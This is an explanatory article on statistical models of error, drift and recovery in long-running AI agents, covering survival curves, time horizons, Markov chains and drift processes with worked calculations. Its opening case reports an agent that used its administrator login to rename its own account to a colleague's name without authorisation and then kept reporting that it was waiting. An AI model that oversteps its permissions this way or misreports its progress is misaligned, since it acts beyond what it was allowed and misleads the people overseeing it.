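# Random-process models of failure, drift and recovery in long-running AI agents

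## Steps, errors, drift and recovery: what the models describe

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, see the results and continue over many steps. A step is one cycle of deciding, acting and observing, and a long task may take hundreds or thousands of steps. At any step the agent may make an error, drift from its instructions or recover from an earlier mistake. Random-process models estimate how the chances of these events combine over a whole run. Most come from older fields, chiefly reliability engineering and survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail). They help people decide how long a task to give an agent and how often to check on it.

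### One run in detail

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then clone the repository and start a server. The agent, which had an administrator's login, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then addressed its question to Alex but sent it to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 actions, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes, the agent had not cloned the repository and its account still had the false name.

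A trajectory is the record of a run from first step to last. In this one, everything that mattered happened in roughly the first 17 actions, and only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

An error is a wrong state that may still be corrected, while a failure is a final breach of the task's requirements. The agent's belief that Alex had received the question was an error, and it led to failure only because nothing corrected it. The evidence appeared in two observations, but the agent responded to neither. If the agent had looked at the chat on its twentieth action, noticed whom it had written to and found the real Alex, it could still have cloned the repository, started the server and completed the task despite its several errors.

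The renaming is harder to classify. The task did not authorise the agent to write to the user directory. If success means only a cloned repository and a running server, the renaming was an error, but the run could still have succeeded. If success also requires the agent to stay within its permissions, the run failed at that moment, whatever happened afterwards. So anyone counting errors and failures must first specify what counts as success. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a malformed tool call can be an error that the agent recovers from, while an unauthorised disclosure is a failure however good the final answer is.

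Recovery is the return from an error to a correct state, either by the agent alone or with help from a tool, a second agent or a person. The recovery rate is the chance per step that an agent in error recovers. Recovery has to correct everything the error changed. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point, for example, would not have restored the account's old name.

Drift is a growing distance between an agent's behaviour and a stated reference, such as its original instructions. Each study defines its own score for measuring that distance. Drift can occur without an identifiable wrong step. For example, an agent told to keep its reports short might write each one slightly longer than the last. By the hundredth report it is clearly no longer following its instructions, but no single report can be identified as the one where it went wrong.

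### The simplest model

Suppose a task requires N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. The agent succeeds only if every step is right, so its chance of success is p^N. At p = 0.99, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Falls below one half at |
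|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

According to the formula, an agent can take no more than about one wrong step in 9,500 if it is to finish a 1,000-step task nine times in ten.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that the error rate stays constant, that every error is fatal, and that the agent cannot recover. The Alex Turner run breaks some of these assumptions. Its 81 turns of waiting were not independent, since a single false belief produced them all. The assumption that every error is fatal is also too strict, because a typo in a code comment may stay uncorrected and do no harm.

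In p^N, N should be the number of steps the task requires, but a trajectory shows only the number the agent took. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Using eighty as N would treat the steps caused by errors as steps the task requires.

These departures bias p^N in different directions. Recovery and positive dependence between steps both make it underestimate the chance of success. With positive dependence, good steps cluster in the same runs, so more runs finish without an error. An error rate that rises during a run makes p^N too high, so a forecast from short tasks will overestimate success on long ones.

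### Hazard and survival

Survival analysis offers a more general form. The hazard at step i, written h(i), is the chance of failing at that step given no failure so far. The survival curve S(N) is the probability of having had no failure by step N. To survive N steps, a run has to survive each of them in turn, so

S(N) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N)).

The simplest model assumes the same hazard, h = 1 − p, at every step, so every factor in the product equals p and the product is p^N. In continuous time, a constant hazard gives an exponential curve, S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard per unit of time. The half-life is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ.

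How much the shape of the hazard matters depends on how far one extrapolates. An agent with a hazard of 2% in each of its first 20 steps and 0.5% in every step after that has about a 45% chance of surviving 100 steps. An agent with a steady hazard of 0.8% has about the same chance, so a test at that length could not distinguish the two. The chance of surviving 200 steps is 27% for the first agent and 20% for the second.

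A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that an agent that has completed 500 steps is exactly as likely to fail at the next one as an agent that has just begun. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies the constant-hazard model to software tasks, but measures task length by the minutes a human would need instead of the steps used in the formula above. It gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, which has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the same model, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is about one seventieth of the length it completes half the time.

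Forethought also infers that if a constant hazard fits the data, tasks probably consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and agents are probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about subtasks seems more secure than the one about recovery. A process with a good deal of recovery can also settle into a constant hazard, as the three-state chain in the next section does, so we can't conclude from the shape of the curve alone that recovery is weak.

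### Steps, turns and human minutes

A hazard is a rate per unit, and studies of agents use different units. Some count agent steps. Studies of dialogue usually count conversation turns, each of which can include many tool calls or none. Others use tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), clock time, or the minutes a human expert would need for the same task.

A run can be long by one of these measures and short by another. The Alex Turner run had many actions but made only two changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues contrast two benchmarks, Vending-Bench and RE-Bench. Vending-Bench simulates a vending business, and its runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of up to eight hours of clock time.

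Human minutes need the most care because the best-known data on task length use them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that human time represents a task's difficulty and does not directly measure how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one attempt what a person would write by trial and revision. The number of agent steps per human minute therefore varies with the model and the task.

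Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 60 minutes. If the agent needs 30 steps for such a task, the constant-hazard model gives a failure rate of about 2.3% per step. If it needs 300 steps, the rate is 0.23%. The failure rate per human minute is the same in both cases.

Human minutes also don't convert evenly into difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without the usual assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That plateau would be hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human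 minute, even if the hazard per step never changed.

### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure that most of this literature now uses, the 50% time horizon. This is the human completion time of tasks at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, generally as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time and T is the horizon, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β), which equals one half at t = T. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This curve differs from the exponential curve of the constant-hazard model, although the two can look much alike over a limited range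 of task lengths.

Published time horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by early 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

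The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

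A horizon also depends on the set of tasks as much as on the agent. METR uses mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before. The assumption that steps are independent is least plausible in this kind of work.

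### Repeated runs of the same task

A 50% success rate can mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. METR reports something in between for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

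The measure pass^k separates the two readings. It is the probability that all of k repeated runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues (2024). A task with success rate q contributes q^k to the average. This expression resembles p^N, but k is the number of whole runs, while N is the number of steps in one run.

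An agent with an even chance of success on every task has a pass^6 of 1.6%. If an agent instead follows GPT-5's pattern and succeeds half the time on the mixed third of tasks, its average success rate is still 50%, but its pass^6 is about 34%, nearly all of it from tasks on which the agent never fails. Rabanser and colleagues use a related score for consistency, the average over tasks of (2q − 1)². It is 0 for the even-chance agent and 0.67 for the mixed one. An agent that fails every task every time also gets the maximum score of 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate.

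### Relaxing the assumptions

Each of the later models drops a particular assumption of p^N. Survival models with a changing hazard drop the constant rate. Frailty models multiply a task's hazard by an unobserved difficulty factor shared by every run of that task, which would produce GPT-5's pattern of always completing some tasks and never completing others. A Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, can allow recovery from errors. The agent moves between correct and wrong states until it enters an absorbing state, one that it cannot leave, such as irreversible failure. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process replaces right and wrong with a continuous distance from a fixed level, and a force proportional to that distance pulls the agent back towards the level. None of these changes settles whether the first hundred steps of a thousand-step task are as hard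 as the same steps in a short one. Analysts assume that they are, which is called the prefix assumption, whenever they treat success rates on short and long tasks as points on a single survival curve.

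## Markov chains with errors, recovery and final failure

The smallest Markov chain that separates errors from failures has three states. An agent is clean while nothing in its beliefs or work is wrong, contaminated while it carries an error it can still correct, and failed once it has permanently breached the task's requirements. Wang and colleagues use this chain to show why detection and recovery matter on long tasks. Unlike the p^N model, the chain allows an agent to recover from an error, but it still assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are the same at every step.

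### Errors, recoveries and breaches

At each step, a clean agent makes an error and becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated agent recovers with probability r, fails with probability b (the breach rate), and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed agent stays failed, so failure is an absorbing state. The transition matrix lists these probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state.

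| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this chain an agent has to make an error before it can fail, so failure takes at least two steps. Some breaches happen in one step. If the Alex Turner run failed when the agent renamed its account, the agent went from clean to failed in a single action, and the chain would need a fourth rate for that transition.

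Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and compare r = 0 with r = 0.25. They chose these values for illustration and did not measure them on any agent. With r = 0.25, a run that starts clean has a 0.97 chance of being clean after one step and a 0.03 chance of being contaminated. It can be clean after two steps either by staying clean twice (0.97 × 0.97) or by making an error and then recovering (0.03 × 0.25), for a total probability of 0.9484. It can fail within two steps only by making an error and then suffering a breach, which has probability 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. Repeating the multiplication gives the later rows.

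| After step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9700 | 0.0300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9484 | 0.0501 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.9325 | 0.0635 | 0.0040 |
| 100 | 0.580 | 0.059 | 0.361 |

With recovery at r = 0.25, the chance of surviving 100 steps is therefore about 0.64, compared with 0.11 without recovery. Wang and colleagues round these to 0.6 and 0.1. Recovery also raises the share of survivors that are clean, meaning free of errors, from less than half to nine in ten. Only about 5% of all runs are clean at step 100 without recovery. If a task requires a correct result at the end, the chance that a run is clean is a better measure of success than the chance that it survives.

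### The long-run hazard

Only contaminated agents can fail, so the hazard at any step is b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated just before it. With r = 0.25, the hazard is zero at the first step, 0.0015 at the second and 0.0025 at the third. By the eleventh it has reached 0.0045, close to its limit of 0.0046. Without recovery it rises for much longer, from 0.011 at the eleventh step to 0.025 at the fifty-first, towards a limit of 0.03. Both q and b are constant in both cases. A hazard that rises during a run is therefore weak evidence that the agent is making errors more often, since uncorrected errors would produce the same rise.

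A short argument gives the approximate limit. If q is small, nearly all surviving runs are clean, and they pick up errors at a rate of q per step. A contaminated agent eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails is b/(r + b). The long-run hazard is therefore roughly

h ≈ qb/(r + b).

With r = 0.25, one error in six ends in failure, and the hazard is about 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.005.

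The exact value comes from the part of the matrix that covers the clean and contaminated states. After enough steps, the proportions of clean and contaminated runs among the survivors stop changing, and each further step multiplies the number of survivors by the same factor. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two block. Writing it as 1 − h, the hazard h is the smaller root of

h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0.

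For these values, the eigenvalue is 0.9954 and h is 0.0046. The approximation is about 8% too high because it treats every survivor as clean, although about 9% are contaminated. It is accurate only when q is small compared with r + b.

| Recovery rate r | Approximate hazard | Exact hazard | Survival over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 11% | under 0.001% |
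| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 31% | under 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0046 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 87% | 23% |

The last row shows the highest recovery rate that b = 0.05 allows. Every error there ends within one step, in recovery 95% of the time and in failure 5% of the time. Even so, fewer than a quarter of runs survive 1,000 steps. Recovery slows the exponential decay but cannot stop it as long as agents keep making errors and some errors lead to permanent failure. If b were zero, the decay would stop, and the chance of being clean would settle at r/(q + r), or 89% with r = 0.25.

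### Chains with many states

An absorbing chain can have any number of in-progress states, such as planning, searching, editing and testing, along with absorbing states for success and failure. Let Q (distinct from the error rate q) be the matrix of transition probabilities among the in-progress states, and let s be the list of probabilities of moving from each of them directly to success.

The chance of being in a given state after t steps is an entry of Q^t. Adding these chances over all t gives the expected number of steps the run spends in that state before it ends. The sum I + Q + Q² + … equals (I − Q)^−1, where I is the identity matrix, just as 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for a number x between 0 and 1. This inverse is called the fundamental matrix, and multiplying it by s gives the probability of ending in success from each starting state. The probability of success within d steps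 is (I − Q^d)(I − Q)^−1 s.

For the three-state chain, the fundamental matrix gives the average time a run that starts clean spends in each state before it fails, which is (r + b)/(qb) steps clean and 1/b steps contaminated. With r = 0.25, that is 200 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones. Without recovery (r = 0), it is 33 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones. The recovery rate does not affect the average number of contaminated steps, because each carries the same 5% risk of failure. Recovery splits those steps into short episodes separated by long clean stretches.

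The three-state chain has no success state, so every run fails eventually. Suppose a clean agent also has a probability g of finishing the task correctly at each step. The fundamental matrix then gives the probability of success as

g / (g + qb/(r + b)).

This result is exact, and it includes the approximate hazard from above. The outcome depends on whether the agent finishes or fails first. If g = 0.01, so the task would take 100 steps on average without errors, the agent succeeds 67% of the time with r = 0.25 and 25% of the time with r = 0.

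Kemeny and Snell set out the theory of absorbing chains in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). Cheung applied it to software reliability in 1980, treating a program's modules as states and transfers of control between them as transitions. The fundamental matrix gives the expected number of visits to each module during a run, so Cheung's model could be used to find the modules whose faults did the most harm to the whole program. The same calculation works for a chain of agent steps if its states correspond to something real.

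### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a pipeline that builds an absorbing chain from recorded trajectories and tests whether the chain is credible. It first represents each step as a list of numbers. These can come from simple rules that record details such as the tool used, whether the agent was retrying and any error code, or from a language model that encodes the text. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each cluster becomes a state. The pipeline picks the number of clusters that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

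Next it counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. It adds 1 to every count before dividing, so that events absent from the data don't get a probability of zero. This smoothing is harmless for common events but may be a problem for rare failures. Suppose there are five clusters, and the data contain 1,000 visits to one of them and no failures from it. The smoothed chance of failure is 1/1,007 per visit. A future run that passed through that state 1,000 times would have a predicted 37% chance of surviving, and all of the predicted risk would come from the added 1.

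TraceToChain then applies two tests and accepts the chain only if it passes both. The first checks for longer memory by comparing the chain with a second-order version, in which the next state depends on the last two. This comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The second checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps that successful runs took.

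Requiring both tests seems well justified. The pipeline accepted the model on all 30 simulated sets of runs from a first-order chain. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, the memory test rejected the model every time, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never did. A chain can therefore predict the timing of success well and still be wrong about how the agent moves from state to state.

The main results cover seven frameworks named after real agent designs, including ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. For each framework, the pipeline fitted a chain to 200 runs and used it to predict another 200. It then compared the predicted and observed chances of success by each step, up to step 50. The largest gap for any framework was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the frameworks' largest gaps was 4.8. All seven chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the lowest p-value was 0.78. With 200 test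 runs, the observed success rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so gaps of this size could be mostly sampling noise.

The runs in this validation were synthetic, although *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calls it empirical. A program drew them from absorbing Markov chains whose structure imitates MAST, a published classification of failures in multi-agent systems, and added some noise to the description of each step. The results show that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from runs that one generated. The paper acknowledges that they don't show whether real agents behave like Markov chains. It did not test the pipeline on raw trajectories from SWE-bench (repairing real software) or tau-bench (simulated customer service), because these first need stable definitions of what to record at each step. Its curves for those benchmarks also come from invented chains.

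The paper's figures for individual frameworks need similar caution. One table gives ReAct a 5.8% chance of eventual success. Another lists the probabilities of moving from each of ReAct's states to success and to failure, and in every state success makes up between 29% and 51% of the two combined. These probabilities imply a chance of eventual success in the same range, so the two tables cannot describe the same chain.

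### What a state has to contain

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains (2024)* treats the whole content of the context window (the text that the model reads at each step) as the state. A language model is then exactly a Markov chain, because nothing else influences its next token. For an agent, this state includes much of the history of the run. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of the same length, there are about 10^500,000 possible states. Two long runs are unlikely to share one, so nobody could estimate the transition probabilities by counting. An agent's state would also have to include the files, accounts and websites that its actions can change.

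A usable chain therefore needs a coarser description of the agent. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "abstraction function" for the rule that maps an agent's full configuration to one of a small set of states. The paper shows that a finite automaton can describe the possible runs of an agent with bounded memory. If an agent can read and write unlimited external memory, a finite set of states may not be enough.

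Recorded runs give some idea of how much a coarse description loses. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labelled each step by the type of action and measured, in bits, how uncertain the next label was. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no knowledge of the past and 1.06 bits given the current action. Adding the previous action reduced it to 0.80 bits, and adding a third made almost no difference. The current action therefore provides most of the useful information, and the previous one adds 0.26 bits per step. With more than 100,000 steps of data, that gain is probably large enough for TraceToChain's memory test to reject a first-order chain. Making each state a pair of successive actions would capture the gain. Few of the possible pairs occur, so the number of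 states would only rise from 25 to between 50 and 60.

In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) studied 10,515 runs by agents reviewing possible security flaws in code and found almost no memory beyond the current behaviour. Dar sorted steps into 29 behaviours, using both the tool the agent used and what it said it was trying to do. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. The richer labels may explain part of the difference from SWE-agent. The current behaviour was also a weak predictor, since 3.3 bits is the uncertainty of a choice among about ten equally likely options. The runs averaged about eight steps and were limited to 20, so they provide little evidence about memory over hundreds of steps.

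Another check is whether the two-step transition matrix equals the square of the one-step matrix, as it must in a Markov chain. In the three-state example, the chance of going from clean to failed in two steps must be qb = 0.0015. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applied this check to hidden states inferred from the output of reasoning models. The sequences satisfied the relation better than randomly shuffled versions did, and a separate test selected a first-order chain in the large majority of runs. However, doing better than shuffled sequences is weak evidence, and these states describe a model's reasoning rather than an agent's work with tools.

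A more serious problem for reliability is that a chain can predict an agent's next action well without showing whether its work is correct. In the Alex Turner run, for example, a chain built from action labels would put the agent in the same "waiting" state whether the message had reached Alex or someone else, even though only one of those situations could lead to success. The clean and contaminated states of the three-state model are hidden in the same way.

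Cho and colleagues' results on predicting failure fit this explanation. They scored each method by how often it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 50% is chance. On SWE-agent, a method that compared each run with two chains, one fitted to successes and one to failures, scored 63%. Adding details of what happened in each state, such as error rates and message lengths, raised the score to 81%. On SWE-smith, a smaller synthetic dataset, these details made no difference.

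*ProbGuard* (2025), an earlier method that learns a Markov chain from agent runs, defines its states by conditions taken from a safety rule. In a household task, a state might record that a fork is in the microwave and that the microwave is on. Such states contain what matters for failure, but someone has to write the conditions for each kind of task. When Cho and colleagues ran the method with plain action labels instead, it scored 68% on SWE-agent.

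### Rates that vary

The chains above also assume that every run follows the same transition probabilities. *AutoSpec* (2026) fitted a chain with five hidden states to coding agents and found that a separate transition matrix for each agent fitted significantly better than a shared one. The task may matter even more than the agent. Dar found that behavior was about twice as similar between two different models working on the same possible flaw as between runs of one model working on two different flaws.

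Pooling such runs can make the process appear to have memory even if each task follows a perfect Markov chain. An agent that has already made several errors is more likely to be on a hard task, so its past helps to predict its future. Pooling also distorts predictions about repeated runs, because a single chain gives every run the same chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the true pass^k is higher than such a chain predicts whenever runs share a hidden factor such as task difficulty, and suggests using the gap as a warning sign. GPT-5's runs seem to share such a factor.

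Errors within one run also differ. A constant recovery rate is memoryless, so an old error is as likely to end at the next step as a new one. *When to Intervene?* (2026) recorded agents' errors on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Among errors that ended in recovery, the median took two steps and the longest took 78. Even at the slowest constant rate consistent with that median, a recovery would have about one chance in 400 billion of taking at least 78 steps. Recovery times probably vary this much because some errors, such as a mistyped command, are easy to notice, while others, such as a false belief about what a colleague has read, give the agent no reason to look again.

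This affects the risk of failure. Suppose b = 0.05, and half of all errors have a recovery rate of 0.49 while the other half have a rate of 0.01. The average is 0.25, as in the example above, but the chance that an error ends in failure is 46% instead of 17%. Dividing the number of recoveries by the number of contaminated steps gives a much lower rate, 0.058, because the errors with the lower recovery rate account for most of those steps. A chain with that rate has the right proportion of errors ending in failure but the wrong timing. Splitting the contaminated state in two, one for each kind of error, would get both the proportion and the timing right, if the trajectories contain enough evidence to tell the two kinds apart.

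## Drift as a random process that is pulled back

Drift is often too gradual to divide into the distinct states of a Markov chain, as with the agent whose short reports grow slightly longer each time. Models of drift therefore use a continuous drift score, D.

Suppose the agent writes each report by imitating the previous one. Each turn then adds a small random change to whatever drift has already built up:

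D(t+1) = D(t) + σξ(t),

where ξ(t) is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. This is a random walk. If the changes are independent, their variances add, so the variance after t turns is σ²t. With σ = 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.3 after 100 turns and 0.95 after 1,000. If the agent lengthens its reports more often than it shortens them, each turn also adds a steady bias α. The average then grows in proportion to t, while the spread grows only with its square root. With α = 0.02, average drift reaches 2 after 100 turns.

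An agent that rereads its instructions before each report has more to correct the further its last report strayed. Models represent this correction as a restoring force that grows with drift. Drift can then settle around a finite level, however long the run lasts.

### A recurrence with bias, noise and correction

A simple model of this kind comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, who studied conversations and counted turns. Their drift score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same conversation. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and has no upper limit. One model is under test and the other, GPT-4.1, serves as the reference. The recurrence is

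D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

The term g is the systematic change in drift, which Dongre and colleagues attribute to imperfect memory or representation. It depends on the current drift and can raise or lower it. The noise η(t) is random, with magnitude at most ε. The correction δ(t) is zero or positive and represents interventions such as reminding the model of the user's goal. An equilibrium D* is a level of drift at which the expected change is zero.

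The simplest restoring force is linear. Suppose that, without noise or correction, a fraction λ of the distance from D* remains after each turn, with λ between 0 and 1. Noise from the latest turn counts in full, noise from the turn before counts λ times, and so on. Adding these contributions up, the distance after t turns is at most

λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + ε/(1 − λ).

The first part is what remains of the starting distance, and it shrinks towards zero. The second is the most that noise can contribute. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, drift ends up within 0.5 of its equilibrium and stays there. A correction of δ on every turn lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ), or 10δ here.

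In their bound, Dongre and colleagues replace ε/(1 − λ) with (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ), where δ̄ is the average correction. This can't be right when δ̄ is larger than ε, because the bound would eventually become negative, and a distance can't be negative. The mistake seems to be that the formula treats a steady correction as shrinking the distance from the old equilibrium, when the correction moves the equilibrium itself. In the linear version, any positive correction lowers the equilibrium, even one much smaller than the noise.

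Choosing λ between 0 and 1 also assumes that drift returns towards D*, so the bound cannot be evidence that real drift does. Dongre and colleagues call the result illustrative and base their argument on experiments.

### The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is the continuous-time version of the linear recurrence, with Gaussian noise in place of bounded noise. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, uses it to describe agents that operate under a "contract", a list of rules that a monitor checks at every turn. The drift score is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking. The other measures how far its recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a compliant reference session. Drift follows

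dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the natural drift rate and γ is the recovery rate, or the strength of the pull back. W is a Wiener process, the continuous form of a random walk. Its change over a time t has variance t.

Averaging removes the noise and leaves dm/dt = α − γm for the mean m. The mean stops changing when m = α/γ. From a starting value D(0), it is

m(t) = α/γ + (D(0) − α/γ) exp(−γt),

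so half of any gap closes every 0.69/γ turns.

The variance v settles where two effects balance. Over a short time dt, the pull multiplies every deviation from the mean by 1 − γdt, which reduces the variance by about 2γv dt. Noise adds σ²dt. The two are equal when v = σ²/(2γ). Starting from a known value, the variance is

v(t) = σ²/(2γ) × (1 − exp(−2γt)).

For small t this is close to σ²t, the variance of the random walk, so a short test may not detect a weak pull. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.01, expected drift after ten turns is 0.048, compared with 0.050 if there were no pull. In the long run, expected drift levels off at 0.5 with the pull but keeps growing without it.

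The long-run distribution is Gaussian, which gives a bound on large excursions. For a Gaussian variable with variance v, the chance of being more than η above the mean is at most exp(−η²/(2v)). Substituting v = σ²/(2γ) gives

P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²).

Bhardwaj derives the same results by following the expected squared distance from α/γ, which approaches its long-run value at rate 2γ. Bhardwaj writes that a higher γ reduces the spread "quadratically", but doubling γ only halves the variance.

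Bhardwaj assumes the equation and requires only that its constants α, γ and σ be positive. The theorem follows from these assumptions, without any estimates from sessions. Bhardwaj calls γ a "design-time knob" that the contract's author adjusts by checking more often or correcting more aggressively. The paper's main result on drift in live sessions is a drift level below 0.27. A level could determine at most the ratio α/γ, which is the long-run mean. For example, α = 0.02, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, γ = 1 give the same mean, but the first process takes ten times as long to return to it.

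### Is it enough for γ to exceed α?

The basic design rule is that γ should exceed α, which keeps expected drift below 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which is mainly about certifying the reliability of several agents together, restates the model and keeps this rule as "the design criterion". The rule is algebraically correct, since expected drift in the model is α/γ.

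As a safety requirement, the rule that γ must exceed α excludes almost nothing. The drift score cannot exceed 1, so its average cannot either, with or without a contract. With α = 0.02, γ = 0.021 and σ = 0.03, the rule is satisfied, yet the long-run mean is 0.95, close to the worst possible score. The model also gives a 37% chance of a score above 1, which cannot occur. The rule also depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying every score by 100 would multiply α by 100 and leave γ unchanged, so the same agent could fail.

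A useful rule needs a lower limit. The first paper provides one, which takes a maximum tolerable drift Dmax and a probability ε of exceeding it. Setting the tail bound equal to ε gives the requirement

α/γ + σ√(ln(1/ε)/γ) ≤ Dmax.

The first term is the mean and the second is a margin for noise. Suppose α = 0.02, σ = 0.03 and Dmax = 0.4. The basic rule requires only that γ be above 0.02. Keeping the mean below 0.4 requires γ above 0.05, and keeping drift below 0.4 with 99% probability requires γ of about 0.101. Bhardwaj also gives a shorter approximation, but its units don't match. It adds a rate per unit of time to a quantity per square root of time, so its answer would change if one measured time in minutes instead of turns. The approximation is also unnecessary, because the exact requirement is easy to solve.

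Even the exact requirement is limited for long runs, because its probability refers to a single moment and doesn't give the chance of staying below the limit for the whole run.

### One crossing in a thousand turns

Take α = 0.02, γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.03 per turn. These are illustrative values. The long-run mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.067, and half of any departure from the mean disappears in about seven turns. A limit of 0.4 lies 2.98 standard deviations above the mean. At a given moment, the chance of being above it is about 0.14%. (The tail bound gives 1.2%, which is safe but about eight times too high.)

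Over 1,000 turns the agent has many chances to cross. For a limit b standard deviations above the mean, a process that starts at the mean takes on average

(√(2π)/γ) × ∫₀ᵇ exp(u²/2) Φ(u) du

turns to reach it, where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below u. Numerical integration gives about 830 turns. The waiting time is close to exponential, so the chance of at least one crossing in 1,000 turns is roughly 1 − exp(−1000/830), or 70%. An agent that starts with no drift takes about 18 turns longer on average, which makes almost no difference.

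That figure assumes continuous monitoring. A monitor that scores the agent once per turn misses brief crossings between scores, and the chance that at least one of its 1,000 scores is above the limit is about 45%. Treating the scores as independent would give 76%, which is too high because high scores come in clusters. On average, a run has 1.4 scores above the limit, but runs with at least one such score average about three.

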